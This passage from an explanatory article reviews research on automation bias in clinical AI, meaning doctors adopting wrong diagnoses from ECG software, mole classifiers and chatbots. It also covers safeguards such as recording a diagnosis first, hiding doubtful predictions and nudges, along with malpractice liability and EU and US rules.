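Both studies began with false alarms, so neither counted patients whose atrial fibrillation the software missed. The *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, describes several patients who went untreated for many years after the software reported a normal rhythm. In another case, a 71-year-old man had clear signs of atrial fibrillation at a local health check, but the software reported something else and he was told to come back in a year. The task force considers such misses less common than false alarms, though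 they may be more dangerous.

### The diagnosis that stays in the record

A doctor who opens a patient's record sees "atrial fibrillation" and may not know the diagnosis came from software. In the hospital study, 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation because of the wrong reading. "Paroxysmal" means the abnormal rhythm comes and goes, so a later electrocardiogram with a normal rhythm does not contradict the diagnosis. The next doctor therefore has no obvious reason to remove it.

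Lindow and colleagues also say that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and can affect later treatment. They found that five of the 12 patients on unneeded anticoagulants had received a correct diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service, which leaves seven with no recorded correction. But they did not measure how often later doctors relied on the wrong diagnosis.

Chatbots could create the same problem on a larger scale. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) warn that doctors could easily copy a language model's errors into a patient's record. They give no figures for how often this happens.

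### Learning from patients' recoveries

A doctor who has followed wrong advice may discover the mistake from her patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test how well doctors learn this way. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

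The classification was useless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
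|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "highly sensitive" | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First experiment, "less sensitive" | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment, "highly sensitive" | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second experiment, "less sensitive" | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the classification look right. At these rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only.

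This cannot explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did. In that experiment, the physicians seem to have paid too little attention to the patients who recovered without the drug. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. If the physicians took "effectiveness" to mean that percentage, that would explain why they rated a useless drug about as highly as a useful one for these patients, but not why they rated the drug differently for the two groups.

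Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians about the AI system's reliability only once, at the end of the first experiment, so the experiments do not show whether the physicians' opinion of it stayed the same. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5. The physicians still thought fairly well of the system after 60 patients, but they may have thought better of it at the start. Their answers did not predict how closely they had followed the classification.

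The effect may not be specific to AI either. The same researchers found a similar pattern among members of the public in an earlier study, and neither study compared an AI system's classification with a person's. Vinas and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to follow a classification when someone knows nothing about the disease or the drug. They object more strongly to the ratings, which the physicians could have based on the recoveries they had seen.

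Doctors usually learn less from real patients than from these invented ones. Results may take months and can be ambiguous. A patient who takes unneeded anticoagulants and never has a stroke looks the same as a patient whom the drugs have protected. A GP who removes a mole because the software labelled it "malignant" will learn from the laboratory whether it was. But if the software wrongly labels a mole "benign" and she leaves it alone, she may not find out until the cancer has spread.

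### Laboratory results and clinical practice

A diagnostic system can itself be less accurate in practice than in the laboratory, as Dreiseitl, Binder and colleagues found in a clinical trial of a melanoma system. Laboratory tests use images that someone has already chosen, while in a clinic a doctor has to decide which moles to examine and take usable pictures of them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more serious case, in which hundreds of US hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot easily discover these error rates.

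Clinicians also behave differently when they are free to ignore the advice. Johnson, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system*, studied a system that recommended tests and drugs for patients with suspected angina, which is chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. Its recommendations were mostly based on English national guidelines. Clinicians used it for 86% of the patients seen after its introduction, which suggests they relied on it heavily.

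But when researchers sat in on 40 consultations, the clinicians disagreed with the recommended tests in almost half of them and kept their own decision each time. In two-thirds of the consultations, they opened the system only after they had told the patient their decision and the patient had left. Some entered the symptoms in a way that would produce the recommendation they wanted. Testing decisions matched the system's recommendations for 74% of patients before it was introduced and 75% afterwards.

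Nobody established who was right when the clinicians and the system disagreed, so the disagreements can't simply be called under-reliance. The clinicians had treadmill test results that the system did not use, and some of the scans it recommended were hard to obtain. They disagreed most often when they had entered the pain as "atypical", but in several of those cases they were sure that it did not come from the heart, so the disagreement came partly from the form they had to fill in.

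In most of the experiments described so far, participants had to look at the advice before giving a final answer. These clinicians, by contrast, could decide, tell the patient and then consult the system for reassurance. Advice that came so late could do little to mislead or help them.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes, tested AI in breast screening on a far larger scale than Dratsch's experiment. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two people. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Radiologists may still have followed some of the system's mistakes, but its correct output outweighed them. Dratsch's experiment, with 12 planted errors in 40 mammograms, could not have shown this net benefit.

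An algorithm affects patients' health less directly than it affects doctors' decisions, as a trial in Kenya showed. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Mateen, Denniston, Riley and colleagues studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care without being doctors, to work with or without a language model. According to epocrates, the model checked each note as the officer typed it and displayed a green, yellow or red alert. The officers decided how to respond. Reviewers who did not know which officers had used the model rated the diagnoses of those who had as more appropriate and their treatment plans as sounder.

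ReachMD reports that treatment nevertheless failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Most patients in primary care get better within two weeks even if the diagnosis is wrong, and the benefits of a correct diagnosis may take longer to appear.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference was at least 0.6 percentage points. An earlier study at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Even if treatment errors caused every treatment failure, 13% fewer errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need several times as many patients to detect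 a difference that small.

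## Measures to prevent harmful changes of diagnosis

Turning the software off would prevent every harmful change of diagnosis it causes, but doctors would also lose its corrections. For every 100 images in Maron's experiment, the dermatologists made about 4 harmful changes and 12 helpful ones. To judge any safeguard, a hospital therefore needs to know how many changes of each kind it prevents.

In the earlier example, GPs and the software disagree about 100 moles, and the software is right about 75. GPs who accept 40% of its advice make 30 helpful switches and 10 harmful ones. If a warning that the software makes mistakes led them to accept only 20% of its advice, right or wrong, harmful switches would fall from 10 to 5, but helpful ones would fall from 30 to 15. The GPs would then misdiagnose 10 more moles than before. Because the software is right three times as often as it is wrong in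 these disagreements, a safeguard makes the GPs more accurate only if it lowers their acceptance of wrong advice by more than three times as many percentage points as their acceptance of right advice.

### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the advice

The simplest safeguard is to have doctors enter their own diagnosis before the software displays its answer. This keeps the two opinions independent, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the doctor is right 65% of the time, the software is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right 88% of the time. If the doctor reads the software's answer first and adopts it, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, the same as the software alone.

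An early record of the doctor's own diagnosis also shows her when the algorithm disagrees, which gives her a reason to look at the patient's data again. The hospital can later use these records to count how often doctors changed their diagnoses, which it cannot do if it stores only the final diagnosis.

But doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may also resist correction. In the COPD experiment, novices who saw the patient's data before the advice copied it less often and dismissed it more often. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy significantly if physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards.

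Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine and just over half still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

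In the first-opinion group, physicians pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before giving their own. In the second-opinion group, they first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

| | Physicians | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 43 (the second-opinion group's first answers) | 75% |
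| AI as second opinion | The same 43 | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 27 | 85% |
| AI alone | None | 87% |

The scores include marks for the diagnosis, supporting evidence and next steps. Both orders led to significantly higher scores than conventional resources. The three-point difference between them was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of the second opinion to 7.6 points in favour of the first opinion. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it does not rule out a smaller effect of the order.

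The 75% did not come from a separate group that worked without AI throughout. The second-opinion physicians got a second look at each case as well as the AI's help, so some of their seven-point gain may have come from thinking again. They also knew they could revise their first answers, so they may have put less effort into them.

The first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient. This is evidence against asking doctors to answer first, at least when the AI is much better than they are. A physician who anchors on advice that scores 87% will usually do better as a result.

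In the second-opinion group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 with the AI's help. The rises were also larger, totaling 102 points against 13 for the falls. Some of the falls may have come from a worse choice of tests rather than a harmful change of diagnosis. A safeguard that prevented all 12 falls would still have lowered these physicians' total score if it had also prevented more than about one-eighth of the points they gained.

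The AI's second opinion was less independent than it appeared. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases, where the AI had seen them, and in 3% of the first-opinion cases, where it had not. As in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, instructing the AI to analyse the case independently was not enough to make it do so. This may explain part of the second-opinion group's lower score, because an AI that repeats a physician's list offers fewer corrections. The trial therefore did not test the safest version of the procedure, in which the physician records a diagnosis but keeps it out of the chat.

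Physicians in the second-opinion group, who answered before seeing the algorithm's advice, spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 in the first-opinion group, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues removed six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half is a short time for a difficult diagnosis, but a GP could hardly spend it on every prescription.

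In the earlier trial of 50 physicians, which used the same cases and scoring, GPT-4 barely improved physicians' performance. The new trial's better result may be due to its collaborative design, as Everett and colleagues believe, but its physicians also had more experience with such tools (8% had never used one, against 32% in the earlier trial) and pasted in the whole case instead of writing their own questions. Giving the AI the full case may have contributed as much to the better result as comparing opinions did.

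Neither group received deliberately wrong advice from the AI, so the trial cannot show whether recording a diagnosis first protects doctors when the AI is badly wrong. It might do so and still lower their average score, since the AI was usually right. Whether a hospital should have doctors record a diagnosis first depends on how often its software is wrong and how much worse it is for a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than to keep a wrong one.

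### Withholding doubtful advice

Designers can also hide the advice that is most likely to be wrong, so that doctors can't follow it. Engineers call this selective prediction. The software gives each prediction a reliability score, shows those that score well, and replaces the rest with a message that it has no answer.

Supporters have often estimated the benefit by assuming that a doctor who reads such a message decides as she would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician reviewed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, as in Jabbour's earlier experiment on explanations. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were present, since a patient can have any combination of the three, and then chose treatments.

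The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of a model's predictions or only the reliable ones. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced each unreliable prediction. These clinicians first had to pass a test showing they understood that the message was not an opinion about the patient.

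Jabbour and colleagues filtered the predictions by hand, knowing the right answers. The model was correct on only about 10% of the 28 predictions they picked out, of 135 in total, and on 91% of those that remained visible. No real filter could separate good predictions from bad ones so well, so the experiment shows the best that selective prediction could do. The table covers only the 28 predictions they picked out.

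| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Treatment correct | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition diagnosed in patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition missed in patients with it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions recovered 8 of the 10 points of diagnostic accuracy that the clinicians lost when they saw the predictions, but only 5 of the 11 points they lost on treatment.

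The clinicians' errors also shifted towards missed disease. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed a condition 46% of the time when the model withheld its prediction and 39% of the time with no AI, an 18% relative increase that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35%, which was significant. The clinicians seem to have become more inclined to answer "no", but not necessarily worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, because their false alarms fell by about as much as their misses rose.

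The most likely reason is that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the test. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, a clinician may diagnose pneumonia without considering heart failure. Their third suggestion, that the message made cases seem harder and led to slower, more error-prone thinking, has less support because the average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

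This shift matters because the two errors are not equally harmful. An unneeded course of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated pneumonia. Selective prediction might therefore suit a hospital concerned mainly about unnecessary treatment, but not an emergency department concerned about missed disease.

Clinicians kept the benefit of good advice when the filter was used. On the cases whose predictions it left visible, they were 80% accurate without AI, 85% accurate when they saw every prediction and 86% accurate when the doubtful ones were hidden. A real filter would also hide some good predictions. By these figures, hiding a bad prediction raises accuracy by about eight percentage points and hiding a good one lowers it by about five, so a filter would help overall only if more than about 38% of the predictions it hid were wrong. The model was wrong on 25% of all its predictions,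 so hiding them at random would make clinicians slightly less accurate.

A filter based on a model's own confidence might not reach that threshold, because some models, like the one for brain tumours, are most confident when they are wrong.

Hiding the AI's doubtful predictions made the most difference for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians. Their accuracy was 72% without AI, 51% when they saw the doubtful predictions, and 66% when those were hidden. For physicians, the figures were 65%, 59% and 63%. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because the groups were too small.

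### Prompts to think again

A designer who cannot tell which advice is wrong can still try to make doctors examine all of it. One way is to use a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think, for instance by delaying the advice or requiring the user's own answer first. Medical educators had already used such techniques against diagnostic errors when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To trust or to think* and reported that they can reduce over-reliance.

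Thinking harder helps only if the doctor knows enough to find the mistake. For example, a ten-second wait won't help a GP who has never learned what distinguishes an early melanoma. Jabbour and colleagues cite later work suggesting that forcing functions may reduce automation bias only when the user has a certain level of expertise.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose. The design resembled the group's earlier trial, which had shown that physicians can still be misled after AI training. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of each physician's cases had planted errors.

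One half of the design showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to set their general expectations. For the other half, three language models from different companies rated the recommendation for the case at hand, and the physician saw the average as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that level but below 100%, and green that all three models gave a confidence of 100%. Even a green light came with a standard warning about AI errors.

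Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be anywhere from trivial to large.

The abstract reports this result only for all six cases together, so it does not show whether the nudge lowered scores when the advice was right. If the nudge made no difference in those cases, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. But it could also have raised them by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was right, by making physicians suspicious of good advice. Both would give an average gain of about 7.6 points.

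In a clinic, these two possibilities would lead to different results. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong, instead of the trial's one in two. A nudge that did no harm when the advice was right would raise the average score by about 1.5 points. A nudge that reduced scores by 5 points whenever the advice was right would lower the average by about 2.5. The trial's high error rate favours any measure that makes physicians more suspicious of the advice.

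The traffic light may also have detected errors more easily than it would in practice. The researchers had planted the mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations, and the models planned for the rating included GPT-5.1, which had not made those mistakes. A model can more easily detect an error if it would have given a different diagnosis. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, it may be just as confident when it rates the answer, and models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake. The light could then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make the physician more likely to accept it.

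The overall score also does not measure whether the physicians thought harder. Some may have reread the case after seeing a red light, as the researchers hoped, while others may have followed the light instead of the recommendation. Following the light would still help whenever it was right, but those physicians would only be relying on a different automated opinion. To tell these two responses apart, researchers would need cases in which the light was wrong.

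### Blame for disagreeing with the algorithm

A doctor who has checked the evidence and still disagrees with the software may worry about being blamed if she is wrong, because the record will show that she rejected the correct answer. If she follows the software and it is wrong, she can at least point out that she took its advice. This fear of blame can push her to agree with the software even when she believes her own diagnosis is more likely to be right.

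How far the wish to avoid blame pushes a doctor to follow the software depends on how much blame each mistake carries. If wrongly overruling the software and wrongly following it carried equal blame, a doctor who wanted to avoid blame would keep her diagnosis whenever she thought it more than 50% likely to be right. If wrongly overruling the software carried three times as much blame, she would keep her diagnosis only when she thought it more than 75% likely to be right. The GP's colleague, who was still 69% sure of his diagnosis after contrary advice, would then switch to an answer he thought was probably wrong.

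Legal scholars have often worried about the opposite problem, that doctors will reject useful advice because following it could make them liable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each person read one of four stories, in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants judged the physician's liability.

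*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), which the same three researchers co-wrote, summarises the US experiments as suggesting that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice than for accepting it. It adds that this may not hold in countries where court-appointed experts decide such cases. An expert can assess whether the advice was reasonable instead of assuming, as a juror may, that a computer's answer usually is.

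People are more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if AI found it than if no AI was used, according to AJMC (2026), a US journal on managed care. Michael Bernstein, who studies how people judge such cases, suggests that they overestimate AI's accuracy. Mock jurors were more likely to side with the radiologist when they knew the AI system's error rate. Publishing error rates might therefore reduce the pressure on doctors to agree with AI and help them judge how much weight to give its advice.

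In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Bernstein and colleagues tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI output affects how much blame a radiologist receives. They had 282 mock jurors read about an invented malpractice case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI output available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI output, then again with it. Nearly 75% of the jurors who read the single-reading version found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care to the patient, compared with 53% of those who read the double-reading version.

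If the two groups were about the same size, that 22-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the order very probably mattered to these jurors. It is less certain that it would matter in a courtroom, because real jurors hear witnesses, argue with one another and see an injured patient. Even with the double reading, more than half of the mock jurors blamed the radiologist.

The result gives radiologists a legal reason to form their own opinion first, which also keeps that opinion independent. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that, according to Bernstein and colleagues, double reading should in theory reduce anchoring and automation bias, and that it may take longer.

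According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI system misses an abnormality. In that situation, a radiologist who sees a cancer might make a harmful switch by deferring to the software's report that the scan is clear. A record of her correct first reading could then be used against her, because it would prove that she had seen the cancer and changed her mind. Radiologists who fear this might resist recording a first opinion, or might stop changing their minds at all, which would also prevent helpful switches.

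### Rules in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of their possible automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

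The article does not yet apply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to most diagnostic software, because it covers AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The awareness requirement in Article 14 is modest. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment knew that alerts were sometimes wrong but still accepted most of the false ones. A company could meet the article's wording with a warning and some training, without measuring whether either had reduced harmful changes of diagnosis or prevented helpful ones.

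In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images or signals cannot qualify, so mole classifiers and programs that read electrocardiograms remain devices. The exemption mainly affects prescribing aids and systems that work from a patient's written record.

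The 2022 version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* warned about automation bias and treated software that gave one specific answer, instead of a list of options, as a medical device. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

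The US test depends on whether a professional can review the reasons for a recommendation, but the COPD experiment showed that doctors who can do so often don't. A single recommendation may make review even less likely, because a list reminds the doctor to rule out other diagnoses. But an unsure doctor can still choose the wrong diagnosis from a list that includes the right one. Regulators could find out which format is safer by requiring companies to test their software on doctors, with some wrong advice included, and to report how often doctors switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one and the reverse.
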